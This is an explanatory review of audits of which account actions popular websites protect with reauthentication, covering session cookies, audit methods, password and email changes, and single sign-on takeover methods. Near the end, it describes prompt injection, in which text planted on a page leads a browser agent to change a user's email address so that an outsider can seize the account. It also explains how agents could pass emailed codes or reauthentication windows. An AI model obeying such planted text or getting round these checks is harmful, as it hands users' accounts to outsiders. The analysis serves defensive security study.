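# Which account actions popular websites protect with reauthentication: the evidence from audits

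## What a gate is and how an audit tests for one

Reauthentication means asking a user who is already logged in to prove their identity again before an action goes through. A shop may let a logged-in customer browse, order and write reviews freely, then ask for the password when the customer tries to change the account's email address. Security guidance recommends such checks, but websites apply them unevenly. Researchers audit sites by creating test accounts, attempting an action and recording what each site requires. The results help show what a thief could do with a stolen login. They also matter for browser agents, which are AI systems that click and type in a browser on a user's behalf. If the user is already logged in, these checks limit which actions the agent can finish alone.

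### The session cookie

Browsers and websites communicate over HTTP, which treats each request independently, so sites use cookies to link later requests to a login. After a successful login, the server generates a random string, stores it with the user's record and sends it to the browser in a cookie. The browser attaches the cookie to every later request to that site. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the cookie standard of the time, describes how the server uses the string to look up the state associated with it. A session is the period in which the site accepts requests as the user's because they carry this string.

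Anyone can check that the cookie is what keeps a user logged in. The procedure in *Shepherd* (2018), a project for studying logins at scale, is to remove one cookie, load the site afresh and see whether the user is still logged in. If so, that cookie did not carry the login. Some sites spread the login over several cookies, so the researchers have to test combinations, and there are soon too many to manage.

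Barth calls what a cookie confers "ambient authority". The browser attaches the cookie to a request no matter who or what caused it. The address in the request determines what happens, the cookie supplies the permission, and the two can come from different parties. In the classic attack, cross-site request forgery, a hostile page gets the browser to send a request to a site where the user is logged in, and the site carries it out as if the user had intended it.

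While a session lasts, the string is equivalent to the strongest login method the site uses, according to the *Session Management Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for web developers. If someone logged in with a password and a security key, the string stands in for both. NIST, the US standards agency, is more cautious. Its *Session Management* says that cookies are suitable as short-term secrets but are not authenticators, and it forbids sites to treat an access token (a similar string that an application holds) as a sign that the user is present.

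### Why each gate is a separate decision

A gate is a check that blocks an action until someone supplies a fresh credential. The site's staff have to decide that an action, such as deleting the account, needs more than a logged-in session, and then build the check. If they never consider an action, it goes through with the session alone, and the audits in later sections count it as ungated.

GLPI is a program for managing an organisation's IT equipment. Its developer manual explains in *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)* that no type of record counts as sensitive until a developer marks it. Even then, if the page still uses an older function to check the user's rights, the request goes through without a reauthentication prompt. Requests through the programming interface never trigger the prompt. Redmine, a project-management tool, had a working gate but shipped it switched off and left it out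 of its settings screens. Maeda argued in *Enable sudo mode by default* that administrators were unlikely ever to find it.

Lists of which actions need a gate also differ. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* calls for current credentials before a user changes their password or email address or ships a purchase to a new address, and elsewhere adds changes to payment details. GitHub's *Sudo mode* covers deleting the account, changing its email addresses, adding an SSH key (a credential for uploading code) and authorising outside applications, among many other actions. Neither list includes exporting the account's data, though GitHub says its list is incomplete.

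Even a site that follows a standard may have no gates. OWASP's *Defenses Against Session Management Exploits* reproduces a rule from version 4.0.3 of OWASP's verification standard, an older edition. The rule requires "a full, valid login session", reauthentication or secondary verification before sensitive changes. Read literally, it allows a site to accept the session alone. NIST requires reauthentication on a timer. A session must end after a set total time or a set period of inactivity, so that someone who walks away from the keyboard does not stay logged in. A site could enforce both limits and still let anyone with a live session delete the account.

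### Coding what a site does

An audit needs a fixed set of codes for what happens when the tester attempts an action. Six cover most of it.

| What the site does | What the person acting must have | Gate? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the action completes | The session | No |
| Shows an "Are you sure?" box | The session and one more click | No |
| Sends a notice afterwards | The session | No |
| Sends a code or link to the registered email address | The session and access to the mailbox | Disputed |
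| Asks for the current password | The session and the password | Yes |
| Asks for a second factor | The session and a phone, security key or similar | Yes |

A notice tells the user about a change without delaying it. A site can send one whatever else it does, so the data should record notices in a separate column. A confirmation box is easy to mistake for a stronger check because it interrupts the user in the same way as a password prompt. For users with no other method available, GLPI falls back to a confirmation that always succeeds and, according to its manual, "is not an identity check".

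An emailed code is hard to classify, and the guidance on it conflicts. NIST forbids email for out-of-band authentication, in which the proof of identity travels over a separate channel from the one the user is logging in on. A security checklist, *Re-authentication on sensitive actions*, accepts either email confirmation or a password as the extra step. The older OWASP standard allows email and SMS for "secondary verification and transaction approval" but not in place of stronger methods, according to OWASP's *General Authenticator Security*. In practice, services tend to accept email. *Evaluation of Risk-based Re-Authentication Methods* (2020) found online services that verify the user by email when a login looks risky, and GitHub accepts a code sent to the email address behind a social login.

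When a user changes the email address on an account, a code sent to the old address is a gate, because the user needs something that the session does not contain. A code or link sent to the new address proves only that the new mailbox works. Whoever holds the session can supply a mailbox of their own, so this check is not a gate. NIST likewise says that codes for validating an address are not authentication.

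How hard it is to get an emailed code depends on who is trying to get it. A thief who has only the cookie for one shop cannot read the victim's email, but an agent in a browser where the user's webmail is open in another tab can fetch the code in a few seconds. Audits should therefore put emailed codes in their own category and count them as a gate against the thief but not against an agent that can reach the mailbox. A headline figure that combines emailed codes with passwords will overstate the protection against agents.

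Asking for the current password has a milder form of the same problem. If a password manager is unlocked and fills in the field, an agent may pass the gate without learning the password. The prompt still counts as a gate here, but its protection depends on how the user has set up the browser.

Single sign-on, where the user logs in to one site with an account held at another such as Google, also complicates the test. The site may have no password to ask for, so it sends the user back to the identity provider, the service that holds the account. NIST points out that the user's session there may still be live, in which case the provider can confirm the user's identity again without asking for anything. This looks like a check on screen, but anyone using the browser can pass it. GLPI avoids the problem with one such provider by sending an instruction that forces the user to type the credentials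 again. An auditor therefore has to check whether the user had to type anything.

### Running an audit

*An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (Krause, Suray and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the procedure. It covers changing and resetting passwords, but the same steps would work for any action.

The auditors went through the top 402 sites in Tranco, a public ranking of popular websites, and kept the 111 on which they could open a free account. They created the accounts between September 2024 and February 2025, using prepared names and addresses, random passwords, and US or German phone numbers where a site required one. To get past regional blocks, they used a commercial VPN, which hides a computer's real location. They turned on a second factor only if the site required it.

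Two researchers then went through each site independently, each in a fresh Chrome profile with no history or cookies. To test a password change, they logged in, searched the settings for the right page, and made the change as instructed. They recorded their screens and filled in a custom form, which had grown to 32 items after the first ten sites. They resolved disagreements by watching the recordings together. They disagreed on 48 entries for password changes (1.6% of all entries) and 197 for resets (6.4%). Krause and colleagues attributed every disagreement to human error, so the codes seem to have been clear, but a single researcher would have left those mistakes in the data.

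A gate can appear before the settings page opens, as a field in the form, or after the user presses the button, so the tester has to finish the action to be sure of finding it. Krause and colleagues found one site that asked for the current password only after they had confirmed the new one. A tester who only looked at the form would have recorded that site as ungated. When the action is deleting an account, every attempt uses up an account.

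### Where the method goes wrong

Some gates appear only when the login is old. Google Cloud's *Reauthenticating users* describes this design for a login service that developers build into their own sites. Deleting an account, changing the email address or password, or turning on a second factor fails with an error if the user signed in too long ago. A tester who logs in and goes straight to the settings will never see that error. Krause and colleagues' sequence suits their own question reasonably well, because a current-password field appears in the form however recent the login is. The same sequence could record a gated site as ungated if it were used to test account deletion.

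A related mistake comes from testing several actions in a row. After a user passes the gate at GitHub, the site doesn't require reauthentication again for two hours, and each further sensitive action restarts that period. A tester who changed the email address, then added a key, then deleted the account would record only the first action as gated, so the result would depend on the order. In GLPI, the window lasts 15 minutes, activity does not extend it, and logging in does not open it. The remedy in these cases is to let the session age, try one action, and start over with a new session, which multiplies the work. Both mistakes make sites look less protected than they are.

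A tester whose account has no second factor will sometimes miss a gate that asks for one, and in other cases will see a weaker gate than many users would. GLPI, for example, requires a one-time code if the account has that set up and otherwise asks for the password, and the user can't choose between them. GitHub lets the user choose the password even when stronger methods are available. For such a site, the audit should record the weakest credential the site accepts, since whoever holds the session will pick it.

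Risk-based checks are conditional gates that appear when a request looks unusual. OWASP lists changes of IP address and newly enrolled devices among the triggers. Krause and colleagues ran into such checks while logging in and call them non-deterministic. Having a second researcher repeat the test is less effective at catching these checks than at catching recording errors. If a site challenged one attempt in five at random, two independent runs would both miss the check 64% of the time. But audits may also meet more of these checks than an ordinary user does at home, because a login to a new account from an empty browser profile through a VPN looks suspicious. *Simple But Not Secure* (2024) reports that some sites store a "trusted device" mark in a cookie and then ask for the second factor less often. A fresh profile never has this mark, which the user's own browser may hold.

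Krause and colleagues also excluded 291 of 402 sites, nearly three-quarters, for reasons that included paid subscriptions, pages they could not translate into English, bans on test accounts, and demands for a signed contract or a passport. The last two demands rule out most banks. Banks presumably gate more actions than shops or forums do, but an audit of this design cannot confirm it, and its percentages should not be applied to banks. Test accounts are also nearly empty, so they will probably not trigger gates that a site adds only once an account has a stored card or a balance.

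### The cookie thief and the agent

Most of the research on these checks is about stopping thieves. Notebookcheck's *Account hijacked despite 2FA* describes the usual method. Malicious software on the victim's computer reads the browser's cookie files, and the thief loads the cookie into another browser to continue the victim's session. The thief needs no password or second factor, because the victim supplied both before the cookie was created. Notebookcheck reports that Flashpoint, a security firm, counted more than 11.1 million machines infected with such software in 2025.

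A thief uses a stolen cookie from an unfamiliar device and usually an unfamiliar address, and a risk-based check can detect either. A browser agent uses the user's own cookie, machine and home connection, with the device already marked as trusted and the mailbox quite possibly open, so the signals that would reveal a thief look normal. The agent's speed or pattern of clicks might still trigger a check, and Krause and colleagues found CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to stop automated programs, on some sites. Device-bound sessions, in which Chrome ties the login to a key that never leaves the computer, make a stolen cookie useless elsewhere but do not stop an agent on the user's own machine.

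In the older literature, the unattended computer is a closer match for the agent than the thief is. OWASP justifies asking for the current password with the case of a user who forgets to log out of a public computer, leaving the session open to the next person. Like an agent, that person has the right device and the right address. But an agent has usually been invited, and may do harm only by misreading its instructions or by following text that somebody planted on a page. When it follows planted text, the user's browser supplies the permission and an outsider chooses the action, which is the same problem Barth raised about cookies.

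How well a gate stops an agent also depends on whether the user recently passed the prompt. The GLPI manual describes a comparable case, a hostile script running inside the user's own browser. The script cannot pass the prompt, but it can act during the window that opens when the user does. An agent could do the same, for at most 15 minutes at GLPI. At GitHub, each sensitive action restarts a two-hour window, so an agent could perform protected actions all day after the user typed the password once in the morning, provided that it performed one at least every two hours.

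## Changing a password: 96 top-ranked sites, 2024 to 2025

Many reauthentication checks require the account's current password, so the form that sets a new password matters more than most. If a site lets anyone with a live session set a new password without reauthenticating, that person can then use it to pass those checks. A stolen cookie stops working when the site ends the session, but the new password works until somebody changes it again.

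Krause and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre, made the most detailed recent count in their audit of 111 sites. They published the final version in August 2026 at SOUPS, a usable security conference, eighteen months after creating their last test accounts.

### What the forms asked for

Of the 111 sites, 96 had a form for changing the password. On 80 of those 96 (83%), the user had to enter the current password. On 11, the user had to verify their identity again before the form would open. The 15 sites without a form referred the user to the reset process for forgotten passwords. Krause and colleagues also mention three sites that offered no way to change a password. These three must be among the 15, since the other 96 all had a form.

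The researchers also report this result as 80 of 111 sites, so it can appear as 72%. The higher figure covers only sites that have a form for changing the password. The lower one covers all the sites in the study, and it counts a site that emails a reset link as one that failed to ask for reauthentication.

The 80 sites are those where the user had to fill in a field, but none of the 32 items on the researchers' recording form shows whether the site rejected a wrong password there. The audit would have counted a site as gated even if it ignored what the user entered. Such sites are probably rare, because ignoring the field would be a glaring bug.

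### How many sites had no check

The published table gives separate counts of sites with a current-password field and sites with an earlier identity check. It doesn't show how many sites had neither, which is the relevant figure for an attacker who has only a logged-in session.

Between 5 and 16 of the 96 sites (5% to 17%) let a logged-in user set a new password without entering the current one or passing an identity check. Sixteen forms had no current-password field, and 11 sites had an identity check. If all 11 were among those 16, only 5 sites had neither protection. If all 11 also asked for the current password, all 16 had neither.

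The true figure depends on how many sites use both checks. If the two checks were unrelated, about two of the 11 sites would be among the 16 by chance, leaving 14 with no check. But a developer who has just verified the user has little reason to ask for the password again, which would put more of the 11 among the 16 and bring the figure closer to 5, though some cautious companies may well do both. A figure near 5 seems more likely, but that is a guess.

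The replication package doesn't appear to settle the question either. Krause and colleagues describe it as containing the site names and the technical protocol with some additional attributes. Determining the figure would require knowing how each site was coded on the two checks. Someone could revisit the listed sites instead, though some of the forms will have changed since.

### The way round through the mailbox

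The 15 sites that sent the user to the reset process mostly rely on access to the user's email, so they stop someone who has stolen only a session cookie but not an agent that can open the user's webmail.

| What a logged-in user needed for a new password | Sites (of 111) | Blocks a cookie thief? | Blocks an agent that can read the mailbox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current password, in the form | 80 | Yes | Yes, unless a password manager fills it in |
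| An identity check before the form, with no password field in it | 0 to 11 | Yes | Depends on the check |
| Neither | 5 to 16 | No | No |
| The reset process, normally by email | 15 | Yes | No |

The identity check is defined only as requiring the user to verify their identity again, so it could be a password, an emailed code or a second factor. An agent with the mailbox open could get a new password at 20 to 31 of the 111 sites (18% to 28%) just by following the site's own route for changing one. This range includes both the ungated forms and the email resets.

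That range overstates the protection at the other 80 sites, because an agent with access to the mailbox can skip the change form and click "Forgot password?" on the login page. Krause and colleagues analysed reset processes on 109 sites, and most of them worked through an emailed link. Some sites also asked for a phone number or a second identifier, and 16 required a CAPTCHA, compared with 5 of the 96 change forms. After the reset, 51 of the 109 sites logged the user in automatically. Four sites had no separate reset process and instead emailed a link that logged the user in and took them to the change form. Presumably that form does not then require the old password, since the user may have forgotten it.

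Requiring the current password stops someone who has stolen the user's cookies, or a stranger at an unlocked computer if the user's email isn't open. It is much weaker against an agent working in a browser where the email is open, or against anyone who has already changed the account's email address to their own.

### How much weight the 83% can bear

If the 96 sites were a random sample from a large pool of similar sites, the 95% interval for the share that ask for the current password would be about 75% to 90%. For the share with no check at all, applying the same calculation to both ends of the 5% to 17% range widens it to roughly 2% to 25%.

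These intervals cover only random sampling error, but the 96 sites weren't a random sample. They were the popular sites that the researchers could get into. The 83% has no sampling error as a description of those sites in those months, but if it is used as an estimate for popular sites in general, the omission of 291 sites is a much larger problem than sampling error. If none of the omitted sites had a form that asked for the current password, the share among the top 402 would be 20%. If all of them did, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is believable, but the data provide no basis for a narrower range.

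The 83% is also an average over very different accounts. The list includes PayPal and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance alongside newspapers, shops, file hosts and pornography sites, so the average may not apply to accounts that hold money.

Testing soon after login probably made the 11 too low, because a site may skip the identity check for someone who has just logged in. It should not have affected the 80.

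During login, 19 of the 96 sites required the researchers to pass an additional risk-based check by email, 7 required a CAPTCHA and 2 required a check by SMS. These groups may overlap, so between 19 and 28 sites added a step at login. A site that had confirmed the tester's mailbox minutes earlier would have little reason to ask for another check at the password form, but it might well ask an ordinary user whose session was three weeks old.

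Leaving optional second factors switched off also makes sites look less protected than they are. For both reasons, some of the 5 to 16 sites that appeared unprotected may have a check that runs only under conditions the audit never triggered.

Recording mistakes matter much less, since the 48 disagreements over password changes work out at only one or two sites per item.

### An older count and a different question

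In *The password thicket*, Bonneau and Preibusch (2010) examined 150 sites with free accounts and found that 111 asked for the existing password before changing it. Three of the 150 had no form for changing a password, so the share comparable with the recent 83% is 111 of 147, or 76%.

The difference of 8 points is weak evidence of progress, because the margin for samples of this size is about 10 points either way. The samples also differ in kind. Bonneau and Preibusch took 50 sites that deal in identity, such as social networks and email providers, 50 shops and 50 content sites such as newspapers, and they mixed very popular sites with randomly chosen ones. The identity sites were significantly more likely to require the old password, so a sample with more of them would have a higher rate even if no site had changed its practice. The two counts do suggest that requiring the old password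 was already normal in 2010 and that a minority of sites in each sample did not require it.

The reason for requiring reauthentication hasn't changed either. Bonneau and Preibusch were thinking of hijacked sessions and unattended browsers. They thought the danger was especially relevant because every site in their survey offered to keep users logged in with a persistent cookie.

A third study adds little evidence here. *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (Markert, Adhikari and Das, 2023) examined what 158 sites popular in 30 countries tell users to do after someone breaks into their account. Its "Password Rotation" code records whether a site tells users that a new password must not be related to the old one, and enforces this. Depending on the group of countries, 38% to 58% of sites did so. On average, 53% did not.

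The code behind that 53% concerns the new password, not whether a site lets users change a password without giving the old one. A site can refuse an exact repeat without asking for the old password, by comparing the new password with the scrambled copy it stores. A site can also ask for the old password and then accept it again as the new one. In the CISPA data, 80 of 96 forms asked for the current password but only 48 sites blocked reuse, so at least 32 asked for the old password and did not block its reuse.

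In their recommendations, Markert and colleagues say that a rotation check does not weaken security because sites should verify the old password anyway, to guard against stolen session cookies and misuse of shared devices. They did not count how many sites verify it.

A smaller problem is that the 53% averages ten groups of countries, and the same large sites are popular in many of them. The 158 sites come from lists with 1,394 entries, so a site on every country's list counts in all ten groups, while one that is popular only locally may count once. Five coders divided up the sites and cross-checked a tenth of them, which is less thorough than having two people test every site. For the question of gates, the study is best left out of the count.

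### What happened after the change

When a site doesn't require reauthentication to change a password, the account owner's best hope is to hear about the change quickly. Krause and colleagues received a notice of the password change from 62 of the 96 sites (65%). In 2010, Bonneau and Preibusch got an email from 21 of their 150 sites (14%), and shops were the most likely to send one. Even allowing for the different samples, the increase is too large to attribute to chance. Over roughly fifteen years, sites seem to have become much more likely to tell users about a password change, but there is little evidence that more of them ask for the old password first.

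The totals don't show whether the sites without a check, where notices matter most, send them. Anywhere from none to all of those 5 to 16 sites could be among the 34 that send no notice. If checks and notices both reflect how much a company cares about security, the sites without a check would tend not to send notices either, and a victim there would find out only when the password stopped working.

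Another 17 sites sent a notice of the login itself. This might alert the owner to a thief who logs in with a stolen password, but it doesn't help against someone who takes over an existing session, because no new login happens.

Changing the password doesn't necessarily end other sessions. Only 8 of the 96 sites said the change would log the user out on all devices. Another 12 said it would end some sessions, mostly leaving the current one active, and 21 logged the tester out without warning. The counts of 8 and 12 include only sites that announced what they would do, so more sites may end all other sessions without saying so.

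Krause and colleagues worry about the owner who changes a password to get rid of an intruder, but whose intruder stays logged in because the old session survives. Ending every session except the current one prevents this, but if the form doesn't require reauthentication, the intruder can change the password first. The site then logs the owner out and keeps the intruder logged in. Ending the current session too would do little to stop the intruder, who can log back in with the new password unless the site also requires a second factor.

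### Why the researchers count some protective checks as obstacles

Krause and colleagues studied whether a password manager could change passwords for its user, not how well sites protect password changes. After a breach, someone who has reused a password on thirty sites has to find and fill in a form on each one, and many people never do. Software could do it in minutes if the sites allowed it. The paper therefore treats a CAPTCHA or a risk-based check as something that "blocks automation", and lists both, alongside second factors, as measures that developers should reconsider.

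The two aims conflict less than that suggests. A password manager already holds the current password, so the most common check, which asks for that password, need not stop it. Often the obstacle is a form that is poorly labelled or hard to find. Only 15 sites labelled the fields of the change form in the standard way that lets software tell the old password from the new one, and only 9 of those also labelled the login form that way. Reaching the change form took between two and six steps. For at least one site, the researchers had to use a search engine to find where to begin.

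When a site asks for the current password can also cause problems for people who use password managers. At the site that asked for it last, the researchers had already saved the new password over the old one in their password manager. They had trouble finding the old entry, could not complete the change, and had to reset the password to get back in.

These untidy forms are not a security control, and a patient attacker can get past them. They may still slow an agent down by accident. If the password manager doesn't recognise a badly labelled field, it may not fill it, and the agent won't know the password to enter. The researchers recommend that sites tidy up their forms, which would remove this accidental protection.

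Their larger proposal is a standard interface that would let a browser or password manager find the change page and complete the whole process. They accept that it would have to accommodate second factors, the site's own security controls and defences against abuse, which they call a hard problem. A site with a reauthentication gate would need to distinguish a password manager acting on the user's wishes from any other software with access to the same session. Requiring the old password would help, provided that the agent couldn't get the password manager to supply it.

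Dashlane, a password manager, used to change passwords for its users from its own servers. According to Krause and colleagues, it had to move the process onto the user's computer, because only there could it pass prompts for second factors and CAPTCHAs to the user and avoid being flagged by risk-based checks. Dashlane dropped the feature in 2022, and the researchers suspect that supporting even some of the top sites had become too much work. A browser agent already runs on the user's computer, and if it can read a settings page much as a person does, nobody has to write separate instructions for each site.

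## Changing an email address: the 2018 audit of single sign-on accounts

Asking for the current password before setting a new one does little good if the site lets any logged-in user change the account's email address, because password reset links go to that address. Someone who has access to a logged-in session but doesn't know the password can change the email address to their own, click "Forgot password?" and set a new password. The email address is therefore far more sensitive than the display name or newsletter preferences, which are often on the same settings page.

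### How much the mailbox can open

Li, Chen and colleagues, in *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, measured what a person can do with access only to the registered mailbox. They started with the 500 most visited websites in the Alexa ranking, found 245 on which they could open an account, and studied the 239 that offered password recovery. Recovery involved email on 232 of those sites. On 213 of the 239 (89%), access to the mailbox alone was enough to reset the password.

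A new password does not always get an intruder into the account. On 12 of the 213 sites, the intruder would also have needed a username that the site did not reveal by email, which left 201 sites. To test whether sites block suspicious logins, Li and colleagues logged in to every site from the same computer once a day for a week, waited three weeks, and tried again from what looked like another country, with a different browser and operating system. Of the 239 sites, 14 blocked this login or asked for further proof, and seven of those were among the 201. That left 194 sites, or 81% of the 239, open to anyone who controlled the mailbox. The count includes sites with an optional second factor, because every such site left it off by default and few users turn it on.

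Those seven sites would probably not flag an agent on the user's own computer as suspicious, so the figure for an agent that can read the user's webmail is closer to 201 sites, or 84%. None of the six financial sites in the sample would reset a password using email alone.

Li and colleagues ran these tests in 2017. When they checked the recovery methods again in April 2019, 198 of the 239 sites had not changed them. Wang, Arora and Reiter tested 50 major sites between August and October 2024 for *The 2FA Illusion*. Anyone with access to a user's mailbox could get into the account at 44 (90%) of the 49 sites that let users log in with a single factor. They also turned on a second factor at the 33 sites that supported one, and 18 of those sites still reset the password by email alone. After resetting the password, an intruder would still have to get past the second factor, unless the site accepted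 an emailed code for that too.

In *Email as a Master Key*, Li, Wang and Sun suggest that so many sites rely on email recovery probably because it is cheap to build and leaves identity checks to the email provider. This is reasonable as long as the address on file belongs to the user.

Neither group of researchers changed the email address before asking for a reset, so their studies would not have detected a site that refused to send reset links to a newly added address. The best evidence on whether sites do this comes from an audit of single sign-on.

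### Breaking in with a Facebook cookie

*O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) examines how much access a stolen Facebook session would give an attacker to other services where the victim logs in with Facebook. The researchers manually tested 29 websites from the Alexa top 500 and 66 iPhone apps.

For each website, the researchers opened an account through Facebook and used it as a customer would, by sending messages, buying things or commenting on articles. Then they logged out and acted as the attacker. They loaded the victim's Facebook cookie into a clean browser, went to the site, pressed the Facebook button and recorded what they could see and do. They did not use the victim's Facebook password unless they said so.

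At the time, the browser built into Facebook's iPhone apps sent session cookies without encryption, so anyone listening on an open wireless network could copy them. Staff who ran the researchers' university network counted 5,729 exposed cookies over about four months in early 2017. Facebook fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

The cookie was nearly always enough to log in. The single sign-on standard allows a site to ask the identity provider for a fresh login even if the user is still logged in there, but only two of the 95 services consistently did so. The dating app Hookup also asked for a fresh login, but the attacker could skip it by pressing the sign-up button instead of the login button. In a larger automated test, Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis later found that 0.8% of sites had fully enabled this protection (*Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management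 Flaws in Single Sign-On*).

A live Facebook session opens accounts at sites where the user is currently logged out, so a browser agent can reach more accounts than those with open sessions. The Facebook session also weakens any reauthentication check that appears only when the login is old. Suppose a site requires proof of identity if the user logged in more than ten minutes ago. Anyone with the Facebook session can log out of the site, log back in through Facebook and have a login that is a few seconds old. The time limit can work only if the site requires a fresh login at Facebook.

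### What the 29 websites required

Once inside an account, the researchers tried to keep their access by replacing its email address with their own and then setting or resetting the password. They published the results of this test for the 29 websites but not for the apps.

| What the site did when someone tried to change the email address | Websites (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Allowed the change without a password | 15 |
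| – and then let the attacker set a password directly | 6 |
| – and then sent a reset link to the new address | 9 |
| Required a password | 7 |
| Did not allow the change | 5 |
| Had no passwords at all | 2 |

The whole sequence worked at the nine sites in the third row. None of them withheld a password reset because the email address was new. At the six sites listed above them, the attacker did not need a reset, because the form for setting a password did not ask for the old one.

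Of the five sites that did not let users change their email address, three took the address from Facebook and two offered no way to change it. Not allowing changes is an effective protection, but it will annoy users whose old mailbox has closed.

Of the 29 sites, five did not let users change their email address and two had no password to ask for. Fifteen of the other 22 (68%) let users change the address without entering a password. If those 22 were a random sample of similar sites, the 95% confidence interval would be about 47% to 84%. Dividing by all 29 gives 52%, but that counts sites with no email setting as if they had protected one.

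The two sites without passwords could have reauthenticated users by sending them back to Facebook to log in again. The published counts don't show whether either site let users change the address at all.

It is also unclear whether all 15 sites made the changes without any authentication. Ghasemisharif and colleagues name four (booking.com, Onedio, Taringa and Teepr Deals) that didn't ask for "any form of authentication" or tell the user. Some of the other 11 may have asked for something short of a password, but if so, the attacker could supply it, for example by clicking a link sent to the new address.

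The sample leans towards sites that people read or browse. It includes the New York Times, the Washington Post, Imgur, Giphy and 9gag, along with some shops and travel sites. By choosing sites that accept Facebook logins, the researchers left out most banks and the large companies that prefer their own accounts. Their appendix lists 30 websites, not 29, and they don't explain the difference. In a sample this small, one extra site could change the 68% by up to three points.

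### Accounts with no password to ask for

Carelessness may explain some of the missing reauthentication checks, but single sign-on also makes checks harder to apply. On 27 of the 29 sites, people who signed up through Facebook could have an account without a password, because 25 sites made passwords optional and two did not support them. The other two required one. Customers without a password cannot complete the most common check by far in the audits of password changes, which is entering the current password.

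The simplest way for a developer to handle customers who have no password is to drop the password prompt, which leaves the email address unprotected. The developer can instead make them create a password and then ask for it, but this adds no protection if anyone with access to the session can create the password.

When the researchers tried to open the settings on the Guardian's website, the site sent them to Facebook to enter the password there. This should have stopped anyone without that password, but the site also let a logged-in user create a Guardian password without any check, and the new password gave access to the rest of the account. Zillow, a property site, also let the researchers create a password without a check, but it notified the account's owner.

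The seven sites that required a password before an email change may therefore have been less secure than they appear in the table. Only two of the 29 sites made passwords mandatory, so at least five of the seven made them optional. A user who had never set a password at one of these sites would have had to create one to pass the prompt. Ghasemisharif and colleagues report that an attacker who did not know the user's password could keep long-term access to 22 of the 29 sites, seven more than the 15 with an unprotected email change. They don't say how the attacker kept access to the additional seven. Creating a first password is the most likely way, because it would also work at sites that did not let anyone change the email address. The attacker could log in with the victim's address and the new password.

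Passwordless accounts also make it hard to compare this audit with the later one of password changes. Krause and colleagues found that 80 of 96 password-change forms required the current password, while only 7 of 22 sites in this audit required a password before changing the email address. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that sites neglect the email setting, because Krause and colleagues created every account with a password, while Ghasemisharif and colleagues created theirs through Facebook. A site could have required a password for accounts that had one and skipped the check for those created through Facebook. To separate the effect of the action from the effect of the account, researchers would have to test both changes on both kinds of account at the same sites.

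The remaining option is to send users back to the identity provider and require a fresh login there. This works for users with no local password, and the standard already supports it. But it adds a step, and some users will have forgotten their Facebook password because they so rarely type it. Sites adopt single sign-on to make logging in easier, so they may be reluctant to add that step even for a change people make once every few years.

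### Services that protected only some areas

The travel company Kayak did send users back to Facebook, at least in its iPhone app, which is not in the table because it was among the 66 apps. The researchers could read the victim's bookings and trip details with only the Facebook cookie, but they had to enter the Facebook password to see payment information, change the email settings or add a traveller.

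Kayak's choice of what to protect seems sensible. An intruder could see the victim's upcoming travel plans, which may itself be harmful, but could not get the card details or change the account's email address. The 15 websites that required no password could have required a fresh Facebook login for accounts created through Facebook, as Kayak did in 2018.

This kind of check is only as strong as the identity provider's own protection, and Facebook's had a gap. Facebook required the password to change an account's primary email address but not to add a phone number. The researchers found that an attacker with the cookie could add their own phone number, use it to reset the Facebook password and then remove it to hide the traces. Facebook emailed the owner about the new number but left the owner's existing sessions working.

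With the new Facebook password, the attacker could also get past Kayak's check and the password prompts at the few other services that had them. Facebook had protected changes to the email address but not the phone number, although either could be used to reset the password. An audit that tested only email changes would have recorded Facebook as protected and missed this attack. The 7 of 22 sites that required a password before an email change should therefore not count as safe from takeover unless someone has also checked how they protect phone numbers and other recovery options.

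### Why the owner may not notice

When an intruder changes the password on an ordinary account, the owner finds out at the next login because the old password fails. An owner who always logs in through Facebook gets no such warning, because the link to Facebook survives the change and the usual login still works. The intruder logs in with the new email address and password, and both can go on using the account for months.

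Ghasemisharif and colleagues found a method that was even harder to notice and involved neither the email address nor the password. Eighteen of the 29 websites let a logged-in user disconnect the account from Facebook. An attacker could disconnect the victim's Facebook account, connect their own, and then log in again with the victim's Facebook account. On five sites, including Pinterest, Quora and booking.com, both Facebook accounts then opened the same account. In the booking.com test, the confirmation went to the attacker's address, and the victim received only a notice that their Facebook account had been disconnected. An audit of email changes would miss this method, but connecting a new login method has much the same effect as changing the email address and needs reauthentication just as much.

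An intruder may be able to combine the two methods at some sites. Liu, Gao and Wang (2021), in *An Investigation of Identity-Account Inconsistency in Single Sign-On*, studied how sites match a login from an identity provider to an existing account. The provider supplies a permanent ID number along with the email address. Sites should rely on the number, but many accept a matching address even if the number is different. As a result, 80 of the 100 popular sites they tested were vulnerable to somebody who had taken over an abandoned email address. Liu and colleagues did not test what happens after an intruder changes the address on an account. At a site that matches by address, an intruder who changed it to their own Gmail address might be able to log in through Google without a password reset.

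Removing an intruder was also difficult. Only 10 of the 95 services let users see and end their active sessions. At 71 of the 95, the attacker kept access despite everything the researchers tried, including changing both passwords and withdrawing the site's access to Facebook.

The researchers proposed an addition to the single sign-on standard to help the owner of a hijacked account lock the intruder out of all connected sites at once. After the owner changed the Facebook password, Facebook would notify every connected site. Each site would end all sessions, wait for the owner to log in again through Facebook, and require a new password. The published design does not mention restoring the old email address. If the intruder's address were still on file, the intruder could request another password reset and take over the account again.

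### An email change made by an agent

An agent that can read the user's webmail can already open the reset links, so it doesn't need to change the registered address. An unprotected email change is dangerous because it can let somebody else receive those links.

Suppose a browser agent reads a page on which an outsider has planted instructions to replace the email address on the user's shopping account. If the site doesn't require reauthentication for this change, the agent can make it in under a minute. The outsider can then request a password reset from their own computer and log in with the new password. Because they no longer need the agent or the user's session, the user can't shut them out by closing the browser, logging out or never using the agent again. A single change by the agent can therefore give the outsider the account until the owner notices and persuades the site to return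 it.

A second factor would limit the damage if the site required it at the outsider's first login. A code sent to the old address would also help, unless the agent could open that mailbox.

### How far the figures apply today

Ghasemisharif and colleagues published their results in August 2018, so their tests are more than eight years old. Several of the 29 sites have probably rebuilt their login systems since then, and some may have dropped Facebook logins. The 68% shows what a particular group of sites did then, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the current rate.

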